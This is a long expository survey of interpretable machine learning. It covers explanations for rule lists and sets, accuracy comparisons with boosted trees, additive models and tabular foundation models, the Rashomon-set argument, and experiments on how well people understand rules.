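The condition of a rule in a decision list may not be enough to guarantee the prediction, unlike a tree path, which always is, even if it is too long. For example, one applicant has an income of 25,000, debts of 50%, two years in the job and one missed payment. The first three rules in the bank's decision list do not apply, so the prediction comes from line 4, "else predict default". That line has no condition, so the explanation has to come from the rules that did not apply.

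Line 1 also predicts default, so it makes no difference here. Line 2 predicts repayment, but the applicant's income was too low and their debt too high, and either was enough to keep the line from applying. Line 3 also predicts repayment, but the applicant had too few years in the job and had missed a payment, and again either was enough. A sufficient reason therefore needs one feature from each pair, which gives four equally good explanations: income and tenure, income and missed payments, debt and tenure, or debt and missed payments.

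The applicant could reverse the decision by fixing both income and debt, or both tenure and missed payments. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev use a general theorem that each abductive explanation is a minimal set of features that shares at least one feature with every minimal set of changes that could reverse the prediction. The reverse also holds, so a program that has found all the sets of one kind can work out the other kind.

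A rule with its own conditions can both leave out a feature that matters and include one that doesn't. Another of their examples has six yes-or-no features and a list that begins like this:

1. IF features 1 and 3 are true, THEN predict A.
2. ELSE IF features 2, 4 and 6 are true, THEN predict B.
3. ELSE IF feature 1 is false AND feature 3 is true, THEN predict A.
4. ELSE IF features 4 and 6 are true, THEN predict B.

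When only features 2, 4 and 6 are true, line 2 decides. Those three values do not guarantee its prediction, because line 1 would decide instead if features 1 and 3 were also true. Adding "feature 3 is false" blocks lines 1 and 3, but it also makes feature 2 unnecessary, since line 4 would predict B even without feature 2. The correct explanation is that feature 3 is false and features 4 and 6 are true. Finding it requires checking the lines both above and below line 2.

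A program can find an abductive explanation for a tree in polynomial time, but the same problem is computationally hard for a long decision list. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev proved that even deciding whether any change to the features could alter a list's prediction is NP-complete. The reason is much the same as with the small trees. Suppose 100 lines each refuse one combination of three answers and the last line approves everyone else. Finding someone whom the list approves then means avoiding all 100 combinations. In this respect, a long decision list is more like a forest than a tree.

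Marques-Silva and Ignatiev's figure for lists depends on how they assume a person would read one. They assume the reader takes the conditions of the rule that decided and adds the first failed condition from each earlier rule. A more careful reader could get a shorter explanation by looking for a failed condition that blocks several earlier rules at once. They conjecture, without a proof, that any fixed method of reading by hand would leave unnecessary conditions in the explanation for some list.

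### When a rule can stand as its own explanation

The rules in a decision set have no order, so a reader can sometimes explain a prediction with a single rule. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) shows when this is valid. If no rule that predicts another class can apply to the same case, the features in the rule are a sufficient reason for the prediction. If the rule also has no redundant conditions, those features are an abductive explanation, which a person can read directly from the rule.

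Siala and colleagues state this for conditions that require an exact value, such as "colour = blue". With ranges, the features in the rule are still sufficient, but one of them may be unnecessary for a particular person. Suppose one rule predicts repayment for incomes of at least 30,000 with debts of at most 35%, and another predicts it for debts of at most 20%. The first rule needs its income condition for people with debts of 30%, but income makes no difference for an applicant with debts of 10%. A condition may also be unnecessary if the fallback predicts the same class as the rule, even when no other rule covers the cases that the condition excludes.

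They checked for conflicts with a SAT solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of logical conditions true together. For every pair of rules with different predictions, it looked for a possible case that satisfied both. The bank's decision set has two rules for each class, which gives four such pairs. The rule about job tenure conflicts with the rule about low income, and the other three pairs don't conflict, so the conflict rate is 25%.

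On average, about 50% of these pairs conflicted in decision sets from the data-mining toolkit Orange, and 99% did in those from Boomer, another rule learner. Boomer's conflicts are expected, because it deliberately adds up the votes of overlapping rules to improve accuracy. The Orange result is more worrying for anyone who wants to read rules one at a time, since its sets contained 175 rules on average.

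Short rules make conflicts more likely. If one rule tests only income and another tests only job tenure, their boxes overlap, so some possible applicant satisfies both. Orange's longest rules had about three conditions on average. The 50% is a share of pairs of rules, not of people, so some conflicts may occur only for combinations of features that hardly anyone has.

Trees have no conflicts, but they often have redundant conditions. Siala and colleagues distinguish two kinds. A condition is locally redundant if the rest of its rule already implies it. For example, if only adults can have a salary, "age over 10" is redundant in a rule that requires a salary. A condition is globally redundant if removing it would extend the rule only to cases for which other rules already predict the same class.

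Globally redundant conditions turned up in 175 of 196 classification trees from scikit-learn, a popular toolkit that builds trees greedily. The checks on the other 21 trees ran out of time, so every tree whose check finished had some. On average, about a third of the conditions in these trees were globally redundant. Optimal trees from Interpretable AI did better, with such conditions in 135 of 177 trees and an average share of 10%. Part of the difference may be due to size, since the optimal trees had 17 paths on average and the greedy ones 35.

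Some of this redundancy may be harmless. A greedy tree can split a group into two branches that both predict repayment, one with a probability of 95% and the other with 60%. The condition that separates them is redundant if the bank uses only the predicted class, but not if it uses the probability to set an interest rate.

Siala and colleagues ran the same check on Anchors, a post-hoc method that samples a model's predictions to find a short rule for a single case. They tested four kinds of model on three data sets and found conflicting rules in all 12 combinations. The share of opposed pairs in conflict ranged from 0.25%, for a random forest, to 9.38%, for a logistic regression. Since a model gives each case only one class, at least one rule in every conflicting pair must be wrong about the cases both rules cover.

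*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports tests of whether rules from Anchors guaranteed the predictions of boosted trees, an ensemble in which each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. Only 3% of the rules failed on one data set, but between 80.5% and 99.7% failed on the other four. The test is strict because a single counterexample counts as a failure, even if it describes a person who doesn't exist. Marques-Silva notes that later work found fewer failures after excluding unrealistic cases.

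### How much this matters for models people can read

A few unnecessary conditions arguably do little harm in a small tree. A path with three conditions where two would do is still short and true, and it gives the ranges that the model used. Marques-Silva argues that if redundancy were acceptable, listing every feature would be an acceptable explanation too. This goes too far, because a list of all the features does not give those ranges. He grants that redundancy does not make an explanation incorrect. His argument is stronger for a path with 19 conditions.

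The two sides also want different things from an explanation. The path shows an applicant which questions the bank asked, while an abductive explanation shows which answers were enough for the result. Fürnkranz and colleagues' test of comprehensibility is whether people can apply a model to new cases without mistakes, and that requires only the path. The bank's four-line list passes this test easily, even though its last line has four different abductive explanations that most readers would probably not work out.

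The hardness proofs concern the worst case as problems grow without limit, but a model that people can read is small by definition. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million possible subsets, so a computer can find the shortest reason for a small tree by trying them all. Even on larger models, the worst case may be rare. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev needed only a fraction of a second per case to remove the unnecessary conditions from their trees and lists. In *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) warns against treating NP-hard problems as impossible in practice, citing the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which is extremely slow in the worst case but rarely slow on real problems.

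This reply applies to forests as well as rules. According to Marques-Silva, SAT solvers can also compute abductive explanations for random forests efficiently, whereas computing them for medium-sized and large neural networks has remained difficult. So a forest's predictions can still be explained, despite the gap between one tree and a forest in the table. But an abductive explanation may contain more features than a person can take in. Researchers have therefore developed probabilistic versions, which are shorter but allow a small chance that the prediction would change.

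Barceló and colleagues note that most definitions of interpretability refer to people, and that their own ranking depends on which questions they choose. They do not present computational difficulty as the definitive meaning of interpretability. A program's running time also does not show whether a loan officer knows what a feature means.

A sufficient reason has to hold for every combination of feature values, including impossible ones. An unemployed person with a salary above 50,000 could count as a counterexample unless someone tells the program that no such person exists. Adding such facts can shorten explanations and remove conflicts between rules, but somebody has to supply them. In their experiments, Siala and colleagues automatically included only the simplest facts, such as that a length of 17 cannot be above 30.

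A loan officer could do all this on paper for the bank's four-line list, but would need a second program to explain a set of 175 overlapping rules. People choose rules to avoid needing such a program. Its explanations would, however, be guaranteed to be true of the model, unlike those from a surrogate model or Anchors.

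## How much accuracy rule models give up

Rudin calls it a myth that a readable model has to be less accurate than a black box, at least when skilled people have prepared the data and the features are meaningful. Tables such as the bank's loan records can meet those conditions, but raw photographs and text do not. Any loss of accuracy also depends on the type of readable model, and much of the evidence people cite for Rudin's claim comes from additive models, which are not rules.

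### Rules and boosted trees on the same tables

In 1993 Robert Holte tested rules that use only one feature. His program, 1R, divides each feature into a few ranges or values, predicts the most common class in each, and keeps the feature whose rule makes the fewest mistakes. On most of 16 datasets then in use by researchers, these rules were only a few percentage points less accurate than decision trees. On one dataset, smell alone distinguished poisonous mushrooms from edible ones about 98.5% of the time. The result also suggested that the datasets were easier than people had assumed. A few points can still be a large share of the mistakes, since going from 95% to 98% accuracy removes three fifths of them.

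Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, ran several kinds of model on 14 UCI datasets, some of which Holte also used. XGBoost is a widely used program for boosted trees, FIGS adds up a few small trees, and the EBM is an additive model. The last column leaves out the hepatitis dataset.

| Model | Kind | Mean accuracy, 14 datasets | Without hepatitis |
|---|---|---|---|
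| EBM | additive | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| XGBoost | boosted trees | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| FIGS | sum of small trees | 80.8% | 81.5% |
| Decision tree | single tree | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| RuleFit | weighted rules | 78.5% | 82.9% |
| RIPPER | rules | 75.5% | 79.7% |

On the hepatitis data, RIPPER and RuleFit were right for 20.6% of patients in every round of testing, the same score as always predicting the rarer class, so something evidently went wrong. Without that dataset, RuleFit is as accurate as XGBoost, and RIPPER's deficit falls from 6.7 points to 2.8. However, RuleFit's models can contain a great many weighted rules, so this result doesn't yet show that a readable model can match XGBoost.

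The setup also limited XGBoost's accuracy. Phua reduced every numerical feature to whether its value was above the median, and trained on only a fifth of each dataset. Boosted trees normally gain a lot from combining many cut-points, but here they had only one per feature. LightGBM, another boosted-tree program, was affected more. On eight datasets its accuracy did not vary between rounds, as happens when a model always predicts the more common class.

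Results differed widely between similar tasks, which the averages don't show. On one of the two credit datasets, RIPPER was the most accurate method, with 83.1% against XGBoost's 82.1%. On the other, the German credit data, RIPPER scored 58.3% and XGBoost 66.9%, both below the 70% accuracy of approving every applicant.

Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, compared 12 interpretable learners on eight tables. The most accurate was SLIPPER, a program that William Cohen and Yoram Singer published in 1999, and CORELS came second. SLIPPER learns rules for one class only, here default, and gives each rule a weight of

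½ × ln(p/q),

where p is the share of the data, by weight, made up of defaults that the rule covers, and q is the share made up of repaid loans that it covers. If p is 30% and q is 5%, the weight is ½ × ln 6, or about 0.9. SLIPPER then gives less weight to the defaults that the rule has found and more to the repaid loans it wrongly covers, and looks for the next rule. The finished model predicts default if the weights of the rules that apply add up to more than a threshold.

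With 2,000 training cases, these models averaged about nine rules and got 21.3% of new cases wrong across seven of the tables. On some tables, they did little or no better than always predicting the more common outcome. The error was 10.8% for predicting which bank customers would accept an offer, compared with 11.7% for always predicting "no". For strokes it was 4.9%, the same as for a model that never predicts a stroke, so accuracy is as poor a measure here as it was for card fraud.

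The Adult data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, allow a rough comparison with a stronger model. Always predicting "no" is right for 75.9% of people, and SLIPPER's rules were right for 84.7%. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) reports 87.4% for an EBM. The rules therefore achieved about three quarters of the EBM's improvement over always predicting "no". The EBM had roughly twelve times as much training data, so the gap probably overstates how much accuracy the rules give up.

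Kumar and colleagues also had a language model write the rules. Their program, CLIPPER, gives the model 100 past cases at a time, prompts it for one rule, and checks that rule on all the training data. The finished rules run without the language model. With 100 training cases, the best version had an average error of 24.5%, compared with 25.5% for SLIPPER, but with 2,000 cases SLIPPER was slightly ahead. The names that make the rules readable also helped CLIPPER find them. When Kumar and colleagues replaced all the names in the tables with meaningless codes, CLIPPER's error with 250 training cases rose from 22.7% to 23.8%.

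Rules do worse when predicting a number, such as a price. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested interpretable methods on 216 tables. On the 79 classification tasks, most methods performed too similarly to produce a stable ranking, and single trees were competitive. On the 137 tasks with a numerical answer, EBMs came first and trees were in the weakest group. A tree predicts the same number for every case in a box, so it needs many boxes to follow a smooth slope, and Billa and colleagues limited trees to six levels of questions to keep them readable. They also found that optimal classification trees were much smaller than greedy ones and almost as accurate, but took about a hundred times as long to train.

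A black box can help build a short rule model. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) describes a method that picks 5 to 30 rules from a set of boosted trees. These rule sets consistently beat other tree-based models of the same size, including those learned directly from the data. In *Tabular Foundation Models Can Learn Association Rules* (2026), neural networks supply candidate conditions to CORELS and a similar program, CBA. On small tables, the resulting classifiers were 1.5% behind those built from the far longer list of candidates that a standard method produces. In both cases, the black box is not used for the final predictions, so readers can still see the whole model.

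### What additive models show

The EBM, or explainable boosting machine, often stands in for interpretable models in general. For the bank, it would calculate

score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in the job) + f₄(missed payments).

Each f is a curve that the program builds from many tiny trees, and a loan officer can look at it as a graph. The model may also include terms for pairs of features. One graph shows everything the model does with income alone, which isn't possible with a forest.

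But this model is a weighted sum, not a box, so a good debt figure can make up for a missed payment, and an applicant gets a list of contributions to add up instead of a rule to check.

Liyanage and Thayasivam reproduce a comparison from the documentation of the software that provides the EBM. The figures are AUCs, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance:

| Data | Logistic regression | Random forest | XGBoost | EBM |
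|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.907 | 0.903 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
| Heart disease | 0.895 | 0.890 | 0.851 | 0.898 |
| Card fraud | 0.979 | 0.950 | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The EBM matches or beats both black boxes on all three datasets. The comparison is very small and comes from the EBM's own makers, but Liyanage and Thayasivam got similar values in their own runs (0.929, 0.887 and 0.983). On the heart data, even logistic regression, which uses a straight line for each feature, is within 0.003 of the EBM. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) test another additive model, which learns each curve with a separate small neural network. It predicted insurance claims better than the other methods in most of their tests.

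Results like these, which people often cite as proof that interpretability doesn't reduce accuracy, are good evidence that additive models can match boosted trees on many tables. They are much weaker evidence for rules, because in Phua's comparison both the single tree and RIPPER were two to three points behind the EBM, even without the hepatitis data.

### Tabular foundation models in late 2026

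Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN, have overtaken boosted trees as the strongest black boxes for tabular data. Developers train a large neural network in advance, usually on a huge number of artificial tables. To make a prediction for the bank, the network takes the past loans and the new application as input and produces an answer without further training. The bank's classifier is then the network plus the entire table of past loans, which together are even harder to inspect than a forest.

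Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the standings at the end of October 2026 on TabArena, a public benchmark with 51 tables and 99 entries. These are some of them:

| Model | Kind | Elo | Improvability | Error if the best method's is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% | 10.5% |
| LimiX-2 | foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% | 10.3% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | foundation model | 1,859 | 7.6% | 10.8% |
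| LightGBM, tuned | boosted trees | 1,410 | 17.1% | 12.1% |
| EBM, tuned | additive | 1,254 | 20.6% | 12.6% |
| Random forest, default settings | forest | 1,000 | 28.0% | 13.9% |
| Linear model, tuned | linear | 988 | 33.8% | 15.1% |

Elo is a rating system from chess. A method with a 400-point lead should win on about ten tables out of eleven. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, so a method can build a large lead from tiny differences. Improvability is a better guide to the size of the gap. It measures how much lower the best method's error is on each table than the given method's, averaged across tables. The last column converts this into a rough example.

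The Elo ratings imply that the tuned LightGBM would beat the EBM on about seven tables in ten, but in the example they differ by only half a percentage point. The EBM is further behind the foundation models, with about a fifth more error than Kumo-Tabular. No rule list, rule set or single decision tree appears by name among the 99 entries, but they would probably rank below the EBM, given how they compare with it elsewhere.

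New models quickly replace those at the top of the table, but they tend to be of the same kind. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that foundation models and AutoML systems, which automatically tune and combine many models, held all of the top ten places in September 2026.

A model that scores higher on average can still score lower on a particular dataset. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN averaged 0.854 on 49 classification tasks, against 0.828 for XGBoost. But *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports the opposite for two large collections of intensive care records. XGBoost scored 0.819 against 0.792 for TabPFN-3 on one, and 0.792 against 0.759 on the other. A hospital that relied on average scores could easily choose the wrong black box, so it would have to test both black boxes and readable models on its own data.

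### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Lesia Semenova, Rudin and their co-authors have tried to explain why simple models do so well on many tables. Their argument starts with the Rashomon set. Let L(f) be the average loss of a model f on the training data, and let f* be the best model in a family F. With a tolerance of θ, the Rashomon set contains

every f in F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ.

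If the bank's best tree misclassifies 15% of loans and θ is 0.01, every tree that misclassifies at most 16% is in the set.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives two conditions under which the Rashomon set must contain a simple model. The first is that every complicated model has a simple one whose predictions differ from its own by at most some distance δ. The second is that the Rashomon set contains a whole ball of radius δ, meaning all the models within δ of some central model. The simple model near the centre is then inside the ball, so it is in the Rashomon set. If several balls fit into the set without overlapping, the set contains several different simple models.

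Suppose the probability of default rises with debt in a straight line, from 0 for borrowers without debts to 1 for those with the largest debts, and borrowers are spread evenly across that range. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for default and 0 for repayment. Even a model that predicts every probability exactly has an average loss of 1/6, or about 0.167, because outcomes are partly random. Replacing the line with k equal steps, each a box on one feature, adds 1/(12k²) to the average loss. Three steps add 0.009, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. Meeting a tolerance of 0.001 takes ten steps.

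The next question is why the Rashomon set should be large. Semenova and colleagues' answer, in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), is noise, meaning the part of the outcome that the features cannot predict. A borrower who loses a job next year looks the same today as one who doesn't. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) lays out the path from there:

1. Noise makes the measured loss vary more from one sample to another. On 1,000 new loans, the standard error of a model's error rate is about 0.4 percentage points if the model is wrong 2% of the time, but 1.4 points if it is wrong 30% of the time.
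2. Flexible models fit the noise and then do badly on data held back for testing, so the analyst switches to a simpler family.
3. In the simpler family, a larger share of all the models is nearly as good as the best one. This share is the Rashomon ratio.
4. The argument about balls then suggests that an even simpler family also contains a good model.

The second step depends on what a sensible analyst would do, so the full argument is not a theorem. Semenova and colleagues did prove that, for ridge regression (a linear model with a penalty on large weights), adding random noise to the features increases the Rashomon ratio.

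*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) gives two conditions for the argument: there must be enough noise, and the simpler family of models must be able to imitate the complicated one well enough. Handwritten digit recognition doesn't meet the first condition, because people agree about almost every image and a good network makes very few mistakes. The second isn't met when a class boundary slants through many features, because boxes can only follow it in small steps.

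Even when both conditions hold, the simple model may not be readable. In the proof, "simple" can mean a polynomial of lower degree, which few loan officers would find easier to read. The proof also doesn't produce the simple model, and finding one can take hours of computation.

The most serious gap is that a Rashomon set is relative to a family of models. Hundreds of trees came within 0.01 of the best tree for home equity loans, which shows that many trees do about as well as the best one, but not how trees compare with other kinds of model. If a foundation model made two percentage points fewer mistakes than the best tree, none of those trees would be in a Rashomon set that included both kinds of model. The choice of tolerance also affects people, since a θ of 0.01 allows 100 more wrong decisions among 10,000 applicants.

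### Pixels and words as conditions

Single pixels make poor conditions because what a pixel means depends on the pixels around it. If a handwritten 1 is a vertical stroke two pixels wide, moving it two pixels to the right turns every bright pixel dark, though anyone would still read it as a 1. A rule that requires one of those pixels to be bright then fails. Adding rules for every position would help a little, but the list would soon be enormous, as it was for the box model of all ten digits.

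Edges are more useful than single pixels for recognising things. But an edge is a difference between neighbouring pixels, so a condition such as "this pixel is at least 50 units brighter than the next one" describes a slanted boundary. Neural networks learn thousands of such combinations that nobody has named.

Words at least mean something on their own. The usual way to turn a text into a table is to give each word a yes-or-no feature, but this discards word order, so "good" counts the same whether or not "not" comes before it. People also word the same complaint in many ways, and each word appears in only a few texts.

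Kumar and colleagues tested rules about words on five tasks, two on spam and three on whether a review is positive. With 750 training texts, SLIPPER's rules were wrong 26.0% of the time, while CLIPPER, limited to the same kind of condition, was wrong 16.4% of the time. More than a third of SLIPPER's mistakes were therefore avoidable without changing the form of the rules. CLIPPER's language model had already learned which words people use to complain, including ones that rarely appear in the sample. Memorised test data don't seem to explain the whole advantage. On texts whose labels were published after the language model's training ended, CLIPPER was wrong 6.9% of the time, against 8.4% for SLIPPER, though in that test CLIPPER had access to the raw text.

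Word rules are still much less accurate than models that process whole sentences. ULMFiT, a neural network from 2018, had an error rate below 5% on IMDb film reviews, one of the five tasks, though it was trained on 25,000 labelled reviews.

Rules can also turn the text into a better table. Kumar and colleagues used CLIPPER to write short programs that find particular values in patients' notes, such as a creatinine level. The programs found 91.4% of the values, and 96.1% of the values they returned were correct. A box could then put a bound on creatinine, which means far more to a doctor than the presence of a word.

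### Readable parts inside neural networks

For images and language, most attempts at inherent interpretability keep the neural network and make one part of it readable. In 2019 Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, which compares patches of a photograph with typical patches from its training images. It might classify a bird because its head resembles one example and its wing resembles another. On a standard set of bird photographs, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same networks without this comparison layer.

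A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as wing colour, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. The second step could be a set of box rules. The first step is still a neural network, though, so a reader can check how the model used "red wing" but not why it predicted that the wing was red.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (August 2026), Madsen, Ismail and colleagues applied a similar idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters. They built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. They also placed a layer between the main network and its output. This layer splits the network's internal state into known concepts and an unlabelled remainder. The score of every possible next token is an exact sum of the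 contributions from these parts. A user can see which concepts raised a token's score and can turn a concept up or down.

Two experiments measured how much the concept layer reduces performance. The first trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer made the models slightly worse, by the same amount at every scale. The second compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. Its average benchmark score was within about 10% of theirs, but those models had used 2 to 16 times as much computation, so interpretability probably doesn't account for the whole gap. The first experiment is better evidence, though it did not include models as large as the largest commercial ones.

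Madsen and colleagues also found that larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied less on the unlabelled remainder. This runs against the common view that bigger networks must be harder to understand, but it concerns only the last step. The network that detects which concepts are present still has billions of weights that nobody can interpret.

Other researchers look for rules in a network that already exists. In 2025 Dan Friedman and colleagues extracted rules from GPT-2 small, an early language model, to describe its features (patterns of activity inside the network). In one kind of rule, "English" becomes more likely if a Canadian city appears earlier in the text and the current word is "speaks". Another kind blocks that prediction when the city is Montreal. About 100 rules of the first kind were enough to describe most features well. The network loses no accuracy because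 it isn't changed, but the rules are post-hoc explanations and can describe it incorrectly.

These models provide similarities, weighted concepts or descriptions of internal activity rather than box rules over named features. Calling them interpretable means accepting a weaker standard than the one the bank's decision list meets.

### Mistakes that a benchmark rewards

Benchmarks compare different methods on fixed data, but Rudin's claim is partly about improving a model over time. As Laub and colleagues summarise it, people can find faults in a transparent model more easily, and fixing those faults may make it more accurate.

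The data on bank customers include a column for how long the sales call lasted, and longer calls more often end in a sale. Kumar and colleagues removed this column because nobody knows the length of a call before making it. Anyone reading a rule that begins "IF the call lasted more than ten minutes" would see the problem immediately. A black box could use the same column without anyone noticing, and its test score would go up if the column were also in the test data.

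If a dataset has a flaw, a random split puts it in both the training and test cases, so correcting the model for it can lower the test score even if the model becomes more useful. This may be why taking account of clinicians' doubts about some of the ventilator rules helped by a tiny amount at a second hospital but not at the first. There is little other direct evidence of how much accuracy people gain by reading a model. People who use black boxes can also look for faults, with post-hoc explanations or by checking the data columns before training.

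Some newer benchmarks come closer to real use. BeyondArena, whose results Cheng and colleagues also report, has 142 tables, and in some of its tasks the test cases come from a later period or from different groups than the training cases. Foundation models lead there too. On the classification tasks, Kumo-Tabular has an Elo of 1,405 and the best LightGBM entry has 1,143, so Kumo-Tabular should beat LightGBM on about four tables in five. That ranking covers 41 methods, including linear models but no EBM, rule list or single tree.

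## Experiments on how well people understand rules

Benchmarks measure how accurate a model is, but not whether people understand it. A rule list that makes slightly more mistakes than a black box could still lead to better decisions if the loan officers using it understand it and notice its errors. Testing this requires experiments with people, but in most of these, participants predict what a model will do, check one of its outputs, or choose the model they prefer. Fewer measure whether people make better decisions with a model they can read.

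### Tables, trees, lists and sets

Besides lists, sets and trees, rules can be written as a decision table. The table has a column for each feature and a row for each combination of ranges, and each row ends with the prediction. One row of the bank's table might contain "2 or fewer" under missed payments, "30,000 or more" under income, "35% or less" under debt, and "repay" as the prediction.

Huysmans and colleagues compared tables, trees and rules for credit scoring in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). The inexperienced users who took part preferred tables and answered more accurately with them. With larger models, they made more mistakes, took longer to answer and were less confident, though the link was weaker in parts of the study. Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that nobody reported whether the participants knew anything about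 the subject, so unfamiliar content may explain some of their difficulty.

Tables may do well simply because each feature always appears in the same place. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an online experiment in which some participants read rules with the features lined up in columns and others read them unaligned. Alignment made people much faster, and drawing the conditions as small graphics instead of symbols helped somewhat. Neither change reduced accuracy. An ordinary rule set might therefore gain much of a table's advantage from being printed in columns.

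Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec compared their unordered decision sets with decision lists and found that people described the boundaries between classes faster and more accurately with the sets. On one collection of medical records, the set had 12 rules and the list had 11. The set's rules averaged about three conditions, while the list's averaged more than eight, counting the conditions in the rules above each one. These added conditions make it especially hard to describe a boundary with a list. Deciding a single case is easier, because a loan officer with one application, for example, only has to find the first rule that applies.

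*Multi-Value Rule Sets* (Wang, 2017) tested how well people could use models to predict single cases. The participants were 66 students on a machine learning course who had passed a screening question about rules. Each student made two predictions with each of five models of credit card default, and each model came from a different learning method. They were most accurate with two kinds of rule set and least accurate with an ordered list. Size doesn't explain the list's poor result, because lists from that method averaged 15 conditions, compared with 23 for RIPPER and 35 for CBA.

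Wang blames the "else if" between the rules and counts the other four models as unordered. This explanation is doubtful because CBA normally produces an ordered list too, and the students did better with it. Wang also helped design both of the winning methods, and two predictions per model is a very short test. The clearest result is that Wang's new rule sets took less than half as long to use as the models from RIPPER or CBA. These rule sets averaged ten conditions, and one condition can cover several values, such as "state is California or Texas".

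### Rules against weights

A weighted sum is the main readable alternative to rules, and earlier experiments gave conflicting results about which is easier to use. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two in a study of 340 online participants, who predicted how a neural network would classify a mushroom or a wine from six features. The researchers called the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that participants could not rely on what they knew about poison or taste.

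Some participants saw a small decision tree that approximated the network, some saw a list of weights, and some saw a mixture of the two. The explanation was on screen in some trials and hidden in others. After each prediction, participants found out what the network had predicted.

Participants predicted the network's answer correctly 78.7% of the time for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine when the tree was on screen. When it was hidden, their accuracy fell to 63.9% on both, compared with 50% for guessing. Hiding the weights made no significant difference.

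Whether people did better with a tree or with weights depended on the data. For mushrooms, people who could see the weights were right 65.6% of the time, and people who could see the tree did better. For wine, people who had to rely on memory were right 72.3% of the time with weights and 63.9% with the tree. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum suits the wine data because the features have more nearly linear effects. The mushroom tree was also slightly smaller than the wine tree, which may have helped.

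In a preliminary study, 24 students described their reasoning aloud. Those who had learned a tree had to recall a feature, its threshold and the next question, and one student misremembered a threshold of 0.72 as 0.56. Those who had learned weights could often manage by remembering whether each feature counted for or against a class, which was easier to retain than a list of exact thresholds.

People who could see the tree had only two or three questions to answer, yet they were less accurate than one might expect. The tree matched the network in 90% of the trials, so following it perfectly would have scored 90%. If people's mistakes in applying the tree were unrelated to the tree's errors, they applied it correctly in about 86% of the mushroom trials and 81% of the wine trials. They had all passed a comprehension test that excluded another 300 people. Some of the mistakes may be due to boredom,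 because the session had 80 trials and took 51 minutes on average.

In the second half of the session, participants had to reverse the network's prediction by changing one feature. For wine, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with the tree. For mushrooms, the success rates did not differ significantly.

The wine result is weak evidence against rules as models, because the tree was only a surrogate for the network. A participant could correctly move a value across one of the tree's thresholds, change the tree's prediction and still fail because the network's boundary was somewhere else. If the bank's tree makes the decisions itself, an applicant who crosses the right threshold gets a different answer.

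### What slows readers down

A group at Harvard University and Google Brain wrote rule sets by hand and varied one property at a time to find out which properties make a rule set hard to use. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of 452. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, recruited 900 and analysed the answers of 367.

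The rules described what imaginary aliens liked to eat or which medicines suited them, so participants couldn't use outside knowledge. In the first experiment, participants checked whether a recommendation agreed with the rules. In the second, they also made recommendations themselves and judged whether changing one fact about the alien would matter.

The researchers varied the number of lines, the number of terms in each line's recommendation, and how often the same condition appeared. They also introduced new concepts. For example, a rule set could define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing" and use "windy" in a later line, or it could repeat the full phrase wherever the concept was needed.

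The table gives the estimated extra seconds per question, counting only correct answers:

| Change to the rule set | Narayanan and colleagues, food | Narayanan and colleagues, medicine | Lage and colleagues, food | Lage and colleagues, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in the recommendation | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
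| Defining concepts on separate lines | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more appearance of the same conditions | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people most. Repetition had a small effect, which was not statistically significant in the later experiment. This matters because many learning algorithms penalise every condition equally, whereas a reader may find a condition much easier the second time.

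The results for separate definitions surprised the researchers, who had expected a short name to be easier than a long repeated phrase. Fürnkranz and colleagues make a similar argument, using the example of a rule set that checks whether an odd or even number of five features are true. It needs 16 rules with five conditions each when written out directly, but only eight rules with two conditions each when it uses three intermediate concepts. They think the shorter version is much easier to understand.

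The alien experiments don't refute this, since the named version there saved little space and made readers look at another line, and the name "windy" had nothing to do with coughing. A bank that defined "secure job" as "at least five years with the same employer" would give people a name they could remember. But familiar names may help less than this example suggests. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that meaningful names did not consistently make people faster in an earlier experiment with rules about family relationships.

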